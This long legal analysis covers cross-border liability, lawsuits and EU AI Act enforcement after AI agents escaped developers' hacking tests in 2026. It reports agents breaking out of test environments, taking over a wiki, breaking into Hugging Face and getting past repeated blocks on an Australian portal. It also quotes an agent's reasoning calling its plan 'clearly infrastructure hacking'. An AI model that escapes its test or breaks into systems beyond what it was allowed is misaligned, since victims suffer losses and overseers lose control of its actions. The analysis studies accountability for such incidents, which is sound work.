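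German law would most likely apply, and it is the most sensible choice. The escape clause offers another way to reach German law, but the developer would argue that running the test in California gives that state at least as strong a connection. If the consultancy sued in California and neither side raised foreign law, the judge would apply Californian law.

The consultancy's clients might have a wider choice of law than the consultancy. If the agent had also published the clients' tax details, their privacy claims would fall outside Rome II, and under German rules they could choose between the law of the place where the developer acted and the law of the place where the harm occurred. The EU's data protection law would also apply if its own conditions were met.

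### Proposals for an AI rule

The European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) proposed common EU liability rules for people and companies that operate AI systems, with strict liability for high-risk systems and a presumption of fault for the rest. These rules would have reduced the differences between national laws, so within the EU it would have mattered less which country's law applied. For systems outside the high-risk list, the law of the member state where the harm occurred would still have set the time limits for claims and the amounts of compensation.

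The draft applied where an AI system had caused harm "on the territory of the Union". The Paris patient could have relied on it, but the patients in Nairobi and São Paulo apparently could not, even against an operator in Ireland. The draft also dropped Rome II's escape clause and its rule for people from the same country. If a Belgian's robot lawnmower injured another Belgian at a holiday house in Spain, Spanish law would have set the compensation, whereas Rome II would apply Belgian law.

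The text never became law. In 2022 the Commission proposed a narrower directive on AI liability, with no choice-of-law rule, but later withdrew it. The formal notice appeared in October 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

Świerczyński (2023) argues that the EU still needs harmonised rules for AI torts, including rules on applicable law. Fossati proposes the law of the victim's home, unless the developer proves that it did not intend to market the system there. Judges would look at evidence such as the language, currency and telephone number on the developer's website. This rule would suit the dosing tool, and both the victim and the company could identify the applicable law in advance. It would work badly for escaped agents, because a developer that never meant to sell an agent to anybody could always prove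 that it did not intend to market it in Germany. The Cologne consultancy would then end up with Californian law.

Lawmakers could instead copy article 7 and let victims of AI accidents choose between the law of the place of damage and that of the place where the accident began. The consultancy could then avoid the argument about Iceland by choosing Californian law. If the three patients all chose it too, an Irish judge would apply one law instead of three. The reasoning behind article 7 partly applies to AI, because a developer profits from its agents and decides where to test them, while the owner of a foreign website has no say.

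Letting victims choose which law applies makes it harder for companies and their insurers to know in advance which law they will face, which is the usual objection, but it adds less uncertainty than it seems to. A developer whose agents can reach any country already faces the law of every place where they do damage, so the choice adds only the law of the developer's own country. The more serious problem is that victims will always pick whichever law is harsher on the company, though EU courts could still refuse to award excessive punitive damages under Californian law. Courts would also need to decide where an AI accident began, which could be where engineers trained the model, where staff approved the test or where the computers ran.

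A special rule would also need a definition of AI. A dosing tool that used a fixed formula could make the same error as one that used a trained model, and applying different laws to their victims would be hard to justify. Several member states made a related point to the European Commission, which concluded in January 2025 that it was too early for AI-specific changes because courts had seen hardly any such cases. Henckel also thinks the existing rules mostly work, since they rarely depend on where the AI system is.

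The accidents of 2026 weaken the argument that there are no cases to learn from, but they do not show that AI needs its own rule. The Commission's report lists purely financial losses, and online harm that occurs in many countries at once, for possible reform. A general rule that treated damage to data as occurring where its owner lives or works would settle which country's law governs the Cologne case, and would apply equally if a careless human technician had deleted the files.

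## Which company is liable, and for which losses?

In the EU, people hurt by a faulty AI product can usually claim compensation from its maker without proving that anyone was careless. Businesses that lose money in the same accident have to prove carelessness or rely on a contract, and many will get nothing. If the agent escaped from a test and was never on sale, the product liability rules probably do not apply.

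Suppose that in 2027 a Californian developer makes an agent that controls the heating in apartment buildings, and its Irish subsidiary licenses the agent to a housing company in Leipzig. After a faulty update, the agent overheats the boilers in a row of buildings until the pipes burst. The losses come to €10 million. Injuries to scalded residents account for €1 million of this, for medical costs, lost earnings and compensation for pain. Residents also lose €2 million in ruined furniture and home computers, including the files on them. Ground-floor shops damaged by the water lose €2 million in trade, and nearby restaurants and offices that stayed dry lose €5 million because they have no customers while the city keeps the street closed.

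### Faulty products in the EU

Product liability makes manufacturers, and sometimes sellers, pay for harm that a defective product causes. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) rewrites the European Union's 1985 rules on it. The victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A passer-by who never bought the product can claim too.

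According to the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*, the directive covers damage to people but not to companies. It applies only to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so it came too late for anyone affected by the accidents of that spring and summer.

Lawyers argued for years about whether the 1985 rules covered software. The new directive lists software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. Its preamble treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer, as DataGuidance's *EU* points out.

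A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. Judges must consider a product's ability to keep learning after the sale, and the preamble adds that a maker remains liable when a product designed to develop unexpected behaviour does harm. The Leipzig developer would therefore gain little by arguing that nobody told the agent to overheat the boilers. A maker can normally escape liability for a defect that arose after the sale, but not if its own update caused the defect, so the developer could not rely on the agent having worked well on the day it was sold.

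The residents can sue the developer, but they may struggle to collect a German judgment in California. The directive therefore makes certain European companies liable as well when the maker is outside the EU. One is the importer, the company that puts the product on the EU market. In the Leipzig case, this is probably the Irish subsidiary. Another is the authorised representative, which the maker has appointed in writing to act for it in the EU. If there is neither, the victim can sue the warehouse firm that stored, packed or shipped the product. A victim who can't identify any of these companies can ask the seller, which becomes liable if it doesn't name one within a month. The same rule applies to some online marketplaces.

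These rules work better for physical goods than for software, since nobody has to store or ship a download. If a company in Shenzhen sells an app from its own website and has no partner in Europe, a Danish user may find no European company to sue.

A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses, if the product broke safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use, as when a heating system boils its own pipes.

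Most AI failures are less obvious than a burst pipe. A cancer patient may suspect that software misread a scan but be unable to explain how. When the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant shows they are likely. The company can still try to disprove them. The presumption greatly reduces developers' advantage from holding the logs.

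Makers can still escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, a defence that could matter for AI. Developers have published many warnings that their models behave unpredictably, so they can hardly claim that the general danger was unknown. But knowing the general danger does not enable an engineer to find a particular fault, and courts will have to decide whether the defence depends on the danger being unknown or the fault being undiscoverable. Member states can remove this defence, as Finland and Luxembourg did under the old rules.

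### What the EU product rules leave out

Most of the shops and offices in Leipzig cannot use the directive, because they are companies. A self-employed translator is a natural person, but the directive excludes property used only for work. If the flood ruined a laptop that she used for both work and watching films, she could claim for it. She could not claim for a file that she used for both, because the directive excludes data used even partly for work.

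Under the directive, no one can claim for pure economic loss alone, meaning financial loss that does not follow from injury to the claimant or damage to their property. A breach of privacy alone cannot support a claim either. If an agent published a family's medical letters without altering the originals, the family would have to turn to data protection law.

The directive may not cover an agent in a developer's internal test, because it applies only to products placed on the market or put into service in the EU. OpenAI used two models in the July test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale. A victim of a similar accident in 2027 could argue that the product had reached the market. The developer would answer that it was testing a version without the protections customers get, on its own computers in the United States. The developer's argument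 is stronger, because nobody in the EU would have bought or used the version that did the damage.

The directive also exempts free, open-source software that people develop or supply outside commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a product it sells is still liable for defects in that product. If a Belgian firm put a free Chinese model into a baby monitor, parents could sue the Belgian firm without finding the model's developer.

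The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help other victims, including businesses, bring negligence claims. Under it, courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's breach of duty had caused the AI system's behaviour. Claimants would still have had to show that somebody was at fault. The Commission withdrew the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, so businesses still depend on each country's negligence law.

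### Negligence and lost trade

German negligence law gives the flooded shops a reasonable chance of compensation. In 1968 Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard the case of a farmer who lost more than 4,000 chickens after a vet injected them with contaminated vaccine. The court held that the manufacturer had to prove it was not at fault, because only the manufacturer could know what had happened in its factory. That reasoning fits AI software well, and it protects businesses as well as consumers. If the Leipzig developer cannot show that it tested the update properly, it will owe the shops for their lost trade as well as the water damage.

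The businesses that stayed dry will probably get nothing. In 2014 the same court rejected a claim by a motorway rest stop that had lost its customers when a truck damaged a bridge and the road had to close. The truck had not damaged any of the rest stop's property. The restaurants in Leipzig are in the same position, because the accident has only kept their customers away.

California's Supreme Court reached a similar result in 2019. A leak from an underground gas storage facility near Los Angeles had driven thousands of people from their homes for months, and local businesses sued the gas company for the income they lost. The court held that the company had no duty to protect them from purely financial loss. One reason was that such claims have no clear limit, since the businesses' suppliers had lost money too, as had those suppliers' own suppliers. Requiring physical damage is at least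 an easy rule to apply, though it can seem arbitrary that a restaurant's right to payment depends on whether the accident also damaged its property.

Deleted files are close to that line. A German appeal court held in 1995 that erasing data damages the property of whoever owns the disk. An escaped agent deleted the Cologne tax consultancy's client files, but the consultancy does not own the disks because it rents space from a cloud company. Its lawyers would have to persuade a court that German law protects the data itself.

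The wiki's host would face a different obstacle in California. In 2003 the state's Supreme Court rejected Intel's claim that Ken Hamidi, a former engineer there, had unlawfully interfered with its computers by sending six emails criticizing the company to thousands of its employees. The court reasoned that the emails had not harmed the computers or slowed them down, and that the time staff spent on them was not damage to Intel's property. OpenAI could make the same argument about the hours a moderator spent deleting pages. The host could reply that the agents did more than send unwanted messages, since they took over the wiki's front page and forced him to end open editing.

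To win a negligence claim in the United States, the victim also has to show that the company failed to guard against foreseeable harm. Lawyers quoted in the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* expect most civil claims over escaped agents to depend on this, and think further incidents will make it easier to prove. The July break-in at Hugging Face already looks foreseeable, because OpenAI had restarted its hacking tests after an earlier escape. OpenAI could say, though, that it thought it had solved the problem by taking the compromised server offline.

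### Is testing AI agents like handling explosives?

American courts impose strict liability for a few activities that remain dangerous even when done carefully, such as blasting with explosives. Judges consider how likely serious harm is, whether reasonable care could prevent it and how common the activity is. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argued in 2024 that training and deploying the most advanced AI systems should count as such an activity.

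This list is hard to extend. In 1990, a federal appeals court considered a leak of a toxic, flammable chemical from a railway tank car near Chicago. The company that had to pay for the clean-up had sued the chemical's manufacturer. The court refused to apply strict liability because carelessness had caused the leak and ordinary care would have prevented it.

The escapes of 2026 look similar, since badly set-up tests let the agents out. Evidence of such mistakes helps a victim prove negligence, but it weakens the argument that nobody can test agents safely. Strict liability would be easier to justify if a developer had followed every known precaution and its agents had escaped anyway. Even then, it might not cover a company that had lost only data, because courts have mostly used it for injuries and physical damage.

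### Hacking laws and an agent nobody instructed

Laws against hacking can cover losses that negligence law leaves out. Under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a victim with losses of at least $5,000 in a year can claim the cost of responding to a break-in and the revenue it lost while its service was down. The Act also protects computers abroad if their use affects American commerce. But the victim must usually show that the defendant accessed the computer intentionally.

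Ballard Spahr (2026), a US law firm, argues that the Act can still apply to rogue agents, relying on a 1991 case. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer. It spread much faster than he expected and crashed machines at universities and military sites. An appeal court upheld his conviction, holding that prosecutors had to prove he intended to gain access, but not that he intended to cause damage.

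The comparison with Morris is of limited help to victims, because he wrote his program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI did not want its agents to leave the test. A claimant would have to argue that a company that knows its agents have escaped before and runs them again intends them to break in. That conduct seems closer to recklessness than to intent. The Act also bars civil claims for the negligent design of software, which developers will raise in their defence.

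DseWiki also let anyone edit, so OpenAI's agents arguably had permission. The Australian Medicare portal is a stronger case because the agent there got past repeated blocks.

Prosecutors may take more interest. Ballard Spahr notes that in June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order telling the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to access computers illegally. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* reports that Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has rejected the idea that agents "break loose" by themselves. He suggested that liability falls on the developers or users who instruct them, but also asked whether an innocent user should be held responsible for a result that nobody foresaw.

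### The lawsuits and demands of 2026

Hugging Face was the obvious claimant after the July break-in. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish the full records of what the agents did and to commit $100 million worth of computing power so that Hugging Face's users could build defences against such attacks. By late July OpenAI had agreed to neither, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. The request came with no lawsuit or claim for damages, and the $100 million was not an estimate of the company's losses.

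An engineer's mistake is the classic basis of a negligence claim, and a claim over an escape that nobody could have prevented would probably fail. The Next Web suggested nearly the opposite, that OpenAI would owe more if its agents had truly escaped by themselves, and perhaps only an apology if an engineer had set up the test wrongly. That may be true of public opinion, though not of the law.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. Its main argument, quoted in Lotz's *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (2026), is that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the complaint, dated 29 September and filed in San Francisco, alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law by knowingly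 accessing Hugging Face's systems without permission, taking data and introducing harmful code. About 700 agents allegedly took part.

LASST relies on a section of California's civil code that took effect in January 2026. Under it, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by saying that the system caused the harm autonomously. The claimant must still prove everything else, including that OpenAI acted "knowingly". As partial evidence of knowledge, the complaint cites the agents' own reasoning, in which one agent called the plan "clearly infrastructure hacking". It is doubtful whether a company knows what its model has written in a log that no employee has read. The decision to restart the tests is better evidence of knowledge, because people made it.

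LASST must also explain why it can sue over an attack on somebody else. It is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which requires claimants to have lost money or property themselves. To meet that requirement, LASST says its staff spent dozens of hours briefing regulators and the public. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so this part of the case is stronger than it sounds. The law does not allow damages, so LASST is asking for an order forbidding OpenAI's agents from entering computers without authorisation. In the first week after the filing, OpenAI publicly called the suit "completely without merit".

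California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, which is something that endangers a whole community. It calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. It also reveals that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a figure that would help any future claimant.

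According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned of the July escape only when Hugging Face told it. In its technical report, however, OpenAI credits its own staff with the discovery. The difference matters because a developer that noticed nothing for a week has a weaker argument that it took reasonable care.

The attorney general, Rob Bonta, also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. The company answered his subpoenas with little more than public information and a few dozen redacted messages, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). The complaint mentions attacks on foreign government databases, but those governments would receive none of any penalties.

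Fifteen other states had already written to OpenAI in August, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Alabama, one of the 15, then subpoenaed the company on 24 August (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). Florida had sued OpenAI in June, and in September it asked a court to stop the company from developing models without independent oversight.

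In November four nonprofits sued five AI companies. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. It lists the Australian portal, an attempt to hack a university library in New Mexico and a false tip to the Philadelphia police. As its title indicates, it also seeks court orders rather than damages.

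The case in Bot Mutiny that is closest to a foreign victim's claim concerns misuse. British Columbia has sued OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge. The province says the company could have prevented the shooting by warning the police about the attacker's use of ChatGPT. If the court accepts that OpenAI owed a duty to people in Canada, victims of accidents abroad will cite the decision.

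Anthropic told investors in September that customers and users might sue over the actions of rogue agents, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026). The Free Press Journal reports that the company called it unsettled whether an agent's actions count as a product, a service or something else. The new EU directive answers much of that question by listing software as a product, but American courts are still working it out.

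### How the companies share the blame

When several companies cause the same damage, a victim in Germany can usually collect the full amount from any one of them, and the companies divide it among themselves later. Suppose the Leipzig housing company had ignored two days of temperature warnings, and a court put 70% of the blame on the developer and 30% on the housing company. The residents could collect their full €3 million from the developer's Irish subsidiary, which could then claim €900,000 from the housing company. If the housing company went bankrupt, the subsidiary, not the residents, would bear that loss. California has a similar rule for financial losses, but for pain and suffering each company pays only its own share.

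A company that deploys an AI system cannot avoid liability by blaming the software. In 2022 Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told a man whose grandmother had died that he could apply for a reduced fare after his trip. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars. The tribunal did not need to consider who had built the chatbot, because the airline had chosen to put it on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate.

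The developer will usually bear more of the blame for a fault that the deployer could not have seen, such as the heating update. The deployer will bear more if it gave an agent access that the task did not require. For example, a hotel makes an avoidable mistake if it gives an agent that answers emails the password to the payroll system.

When an accident happens during a test, a contractor may share the blame, as Irregular may for the incidents with Anthropic's models. A victim could sue both companies. In California, a company is generally not liable for an independent contractor's carelessness, except when the work carries a special danger without precautions. Running hacking agents fits that exception well. Anthropic would also have to answer for its own conduct, since it could have checked the connection before starting and read the transcripts sooner.

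Congress may make it simpler to decide who is liable. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). It is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer. The rule would help a third party such as a wiki's host only if the final text protected people outside the United States.

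### What a contract can cap

Software contracts commonly limit what the supplier must pay, often to the fees the customer paid in the previous year. The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 has become the main test of such a limit. The US airline Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights and put its losses at more than $500 million. It sued CrowdStrike in Georgia that October. CrowdStrike's lawyers said the contract capped its liability in the single-digit millions, which would be at most 2% of Delta's claimed losses.

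Delta has tried to get round the liability cap by alleging more than an ordinary breach of contract. It says CrowdStrike was grossly negligent, because testing the update on a single computer would have revealed the fault. It also says CrowdStrike entered its computers without permission, because Delta had switched off automatic updates. In May 2025 a judge allowed both claims to go forward. The ruling means a cap may not protect a supplier that skips a basic test, though the judge did not decide whether Delta was right. The permission claim could matter even more for AI, because a customer could make it whenever an agent entered a system the customer had closed to it.

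Anthropic has warned that the liability caps in its contracts may not be "enforceable or adequate" when claims arise from what autonomous agents do, the Free Press Journal reports.

A liability cap binds only the customer that agreed to it. If the Leipzig contract limits the developer's liability to €200,000, that limit does not apply to the residents, and under the new directive no contract can restrict their rights against the maker. But if the housing company pays the flooded shops €2 million and asks the developer for the money, the developer will offer only €200,000. The housing company may get more, because German law does not let a company use its standard terms to limit its liability for gross negligence, and it restricts such caps in other cases too. A small landlord would have to decide whether trying to recover more was worth the cost of a lawsuit.

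### What each claim recovers in Leipzig

The outcome also depends on how the agent came to control the boilers. Suppose the housing company had never licensed it, and it had instead escaped from a test in California, broken into the heating controls and done the same damage. The residents could no longer rely on the EU product rules, and probably not on the German rule that makes a manufacturer prove it took care, since that rule protects people against goods on the market. They would have to prove that the developer had run its test carelessly. The table shows the most that all the victims together could recover under each kind of claim. The amounts overlap, so they can't be added together.

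| Claim | Most they could recover if the housing company licensed the agent | Most they could recover if the agent escaped from a test | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU product rules | €3 million | Nothing, most likely | Companies cannot claim, and the product must have reached the EU market |
| German negligence law | €5 million | €5 million | Fault, which the victims must prove themselves in the escape case |
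| Californian negligence law | €5 million | €5 million | Proof of carelessness |
| US strict liability for dangerous activities | Nothing | €5 million, but unlikely | Courts would have to add AI testing to a short list |
| US hacking laws | Nothing, since the agent had permission | Little, mainly for owners of the computers it entered | Proof of intent |
| Housing company's contract with the developer | €200,000 towards what it has paid others, unless the cap fails | Nothing, since there is no contract | The cap |

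Nearby restaurants and offices would not recover the €5 million they lost through any of these claims. They could claim on their own insurance, but business interruption policies often pay only when the insured premises are physically damaged, and theirs did not flood.

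## What can regulators in the harmed country do?

A regulator can question a foreign AI developer, order changes and impose a fine without waiting for a victim to sue. It has this power mainly because the developer wants to keep doing business in the regulator's country. The European Union has the most detailed rules, in its AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that make general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. By early December it had fined none of them, and lawyers disagreed about whether the act covers a model that escapes during a test.

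### How the AI Act reaches companies abroad

*Article 2* of the EU AI Act covers any company that puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Selling access over the internet is enough, so a Californian developer can come under the act without a European office. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a foreign company must appoint a representative in the EU before it starts selling, which gives officials a contact in Europe.

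The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must test the model, assess and reduce its dangers, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission's AI Office supervises these models for the whole EU. Austrian officials would therefore not lead an investigation of OpenAI under these rules, even though the wiki's host lives in Austria.

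The act's reach depends more on where a developer sells its AI than on where the AI does damage. Suppose a developer that sold nothing in Europe lost control of an agent, and the agent wrecked an Austrian website. Officials would have to rely on another part of article 2, which covers foreign AI systems whose output people use in the EU. The act's preamble limits this to output that the company intended for use there. Because the agent escaped, its output in Austria wasn't intended, so the act probably wouldn't cover the developer.

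### The duty to report

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". An incident is serious under the act if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

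The deadlines in days are set in a code of practice rather than in Article 55. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply, and OpenAI and Anthropic have done so. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists the deadlines as two days for reporting a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. A company that does not yet have all the facts must still report what it knows, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

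These deadlines start when the company learns that its model was involved. Anthropic found its April incident in July, so a report within five days of that discovery would have been on time under the code, even though the incident was three months old.

OpenAI's report on the German-language wiki shows how uncertain the duty to report is. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, confirmed on 7 September that the Commission had received the report but would not say when OpenAI had sent it. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* argues that the date is the main question, because OpenAI's leaders knew about the wiki weeks before the company spoke publicly. TNW also notes that nobody has explained which obligation the report was meant to meet. The agents stole nothing, and the moderator's lost evenings are hard to describe as serious harm to property. The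 episode might count as a cybersecurity breach, but the wiki let anyone edit. OpenAI may not have been required to file the report.

Article 55 also does nothing to ensure that victims find out. The company must inform officials, but the article doesn't require them to tell the owner of a damaged website.

### Does the act cover an escaped test model?

Article 2 of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a model on the market or into service. Lawmakers wanted to protect scientific freedom and let companies develop products without regulators supervising every experiment. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the act defines as a temporary trial outside the laboratory to gather data on how a system does its intended job. An escaped agent acts in the real world, but OpenAI and Anthropic can argue that an escape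 is not such a trial because they meant to keep their agents inside.

The Commission told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that internal use of a model, including the tests at OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing it on the market. It planned to assess each incident separately. The Commission's FAQ gives some support for this reading, since it treats internal use as market placement if the use is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. A developer could argue that a hacking test meets neither condition, at least until something goes wrong. The Commission could answer that a company cannot responsibly sell a model without testing it, so the test is essential to the service.

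The European Commission's *Recital 115*, part of the preamble, helps the Commission more. It describes the reporting duty as covering serious incidents caused by "the development or use of the model", and much of a model's development happens before anyone can buy it. A preamble can help judges interpret an article but cannot override it, so the recital doesn't settle the matter.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the act, told MLex that case-by-case assessment was "not enough for legal certainty". He wants the Commission to explain its interpretation soon, and thinks the act would need updating if the exemption protected models that break out of tests. He believes the danger begins once the technology exists, even before the public can use it. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the Irish firm William Fry, says the act is not enough to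 regulate the most advanced models. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, says nobody can read the act as creating a "regulatory black hole" around an agent that has left its test.

Uuk's reading gives the more sensible result, but Lagodinsky is right that a company facing a large fine could reasonably dispute it. The Commission's position is stronger when the model is already on sale, as GPT-5.6 Sol was during OpenAI's July test, because the exemption covers only what happens before a model goes on sale. But TNW reports that OpenAI blamed the Hugging Face break-in mainly on a research model it had never released.

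Judges may eventually have to decide, since according to the FAQ only the Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively. Lawmakers could avoid the argument by applying the safety duties as soon as a company has trained a sufficiently powerful model. The duties would still have to require some connection to Europe, because the EU could hardly supervise every laboratory in the world. A reasonable connection would be that the company sells other models in the EU.

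### Fines and other powers

Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. The Commission must find that the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently. It can also fine a company for giving misleading information or refusing access to a model. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

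When the European Commission investigates a model, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it demand the same access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer turn off logging, so that the company cannot see what the evaluators try.

The European Commission can request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to its *Article 93*, and a company that refuses risks a fine. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. This contradicts Scannell, who told MLex that the AI Office could not restrict models from the European market. Scannell is right, though, that a restriction may achieve little if people can still find the model on the internet. It is also a poor remedy for an accident with an unreleased research model, which is not on the market.

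### What the Commission has done about the 2026 incidents

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their hacking incidents before announcing them, according to officials quoted in Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. By early September the Commission had used its new powers for the first time, sending information requests to more than 30 AI companies worldwide, which it did not name. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported that some developers received no request because the Commission had already been talking to them closely.

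In October the Commission was investigating both companies, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said that the AI Office's requests to developers covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Officials also called a special meeting of the act's scientific panel on 9 October to discuss models escaping control.

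Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or slip to January. Two days later, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the companies' answers. Officials had asked, among other things, whether the breaches affected any organisation based in the EU. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, despite the exemption.

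After opening proceedings, the Commission would still have to send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply before it could find a breach. An appeal to the Court of Justice could then take years.

The companies also have a good argument that the Commission cannot fine them for conduct that came before its power to do so. The act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but its article on fines took effect a year later, after the wiki takeover, the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's three incidents. The Commission would have a stronger case over anything that happened from 2 August 2026 onwards, such as a late report or an incomplete answer. If OpenAI's leaders already knew about the wiki in August and the act required a report, some of the delay in reporting falls in that period.

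The AI Office is also small for the job. In the months before the power to fine took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The Commission then added 38 people to monitor AI companies (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*).

### What data protection law has achieved

Since 2018, the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has applied to foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. Its record suggests that regulators have a great deal of power over foreign companies that want European customers but very little over others.

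In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because it saw no legal basis for training ChatGPT on personal information. OpenAI had no office in the EU at the time, only a representative. It blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding an age check, giving users more information, and letting them object to the use of their data for training. The authority got these changes without help from an American court or agency.

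Clearview AI, an American company, built a facial recognition database from billions of photos on the internet, including photos of Europeans. Regulators in Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview said it had no customers or place of business in the EU and called the Dutch fine unenforceable. By late 2025 it had apparently paid nothing. A California court would not have helped to collect the money, because the state's law on foreign judgments excludes fines.

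OpenAI and Anthropic have European customers and subsidiaries, so under the AI Act they are in much the same position as OpenAI was in Italy. A small developer that publishes a free model and sells nothing in Europe is in a position closer to Clearview's. Kenya or Australia could also threaten to shut a developer out, but losing either market would cost the developer much less than losing the EU.

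Large fines can take a long time to collect, even from companies with offices in Europe. Ireland's regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the United States. Meta appealed, and Ireland does not collect such fines until a court has confirmed them. The European Commission has also fined foreign companies, including the online marketplace Temu, which it fined €200 million in May 2026 under its rules for online platforms (Eunews, 2026).

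### What regulators cannot do for victims

Victims get no share of a fine, so even a €300 million fine over the wiki would not compensate its moderator for any of their time. The GDPR, however, gives anyone who suffers damage from a breach of its rules a right to compensation. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that the claimant must show actual damage, but that it need not be serious. This right helps only if an agent has misused personal data, and a developer could still dispute whether the GDPR covers a test in California.

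Victims also have little say in the Commission's investigation. If proceedings began with a complaint from a company that builds products on the model, the Commission must hear that company before closing the case. The 2026 regulation doesn't give the owner of a damaged website the same right. It also protects business secrets in the Commission's files, so a victim who hoped to use the developer's logs in a lawsuit might never see them.

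Regulators also depend heavily on the company to discover the accident, because it cannot report one it has not noticed. Outside researchers, not OpenAI or the AI Office, revealed the wiki takeover. The reporting deadlines may even give companies less reason to look for accidents, since they start only when the company becomes aware of one. The Commission could reduce this problem by treating poor monitoring as a breach in itself, because the act requires companies to assess and reduce risks even when no accident has happened. That would work only if the exemption for testing did not apply.

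The AI Office can write to an American developer, interview staff who agree to talk and punish false answers, but US authorities do not have to help it check those answers. A 2006 law allows the US Federal Trade Commission to gather evidence for foreign regulators but does not require it to. Political tension between the US and the EU makes help less likely. McNeil notes that recent EU antitrust fines on American technology companies had annoyed President Trump. In December 2025 the US government barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the EU's platform rules, from entering the country.

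## When is a state responsible for what an AI system did?

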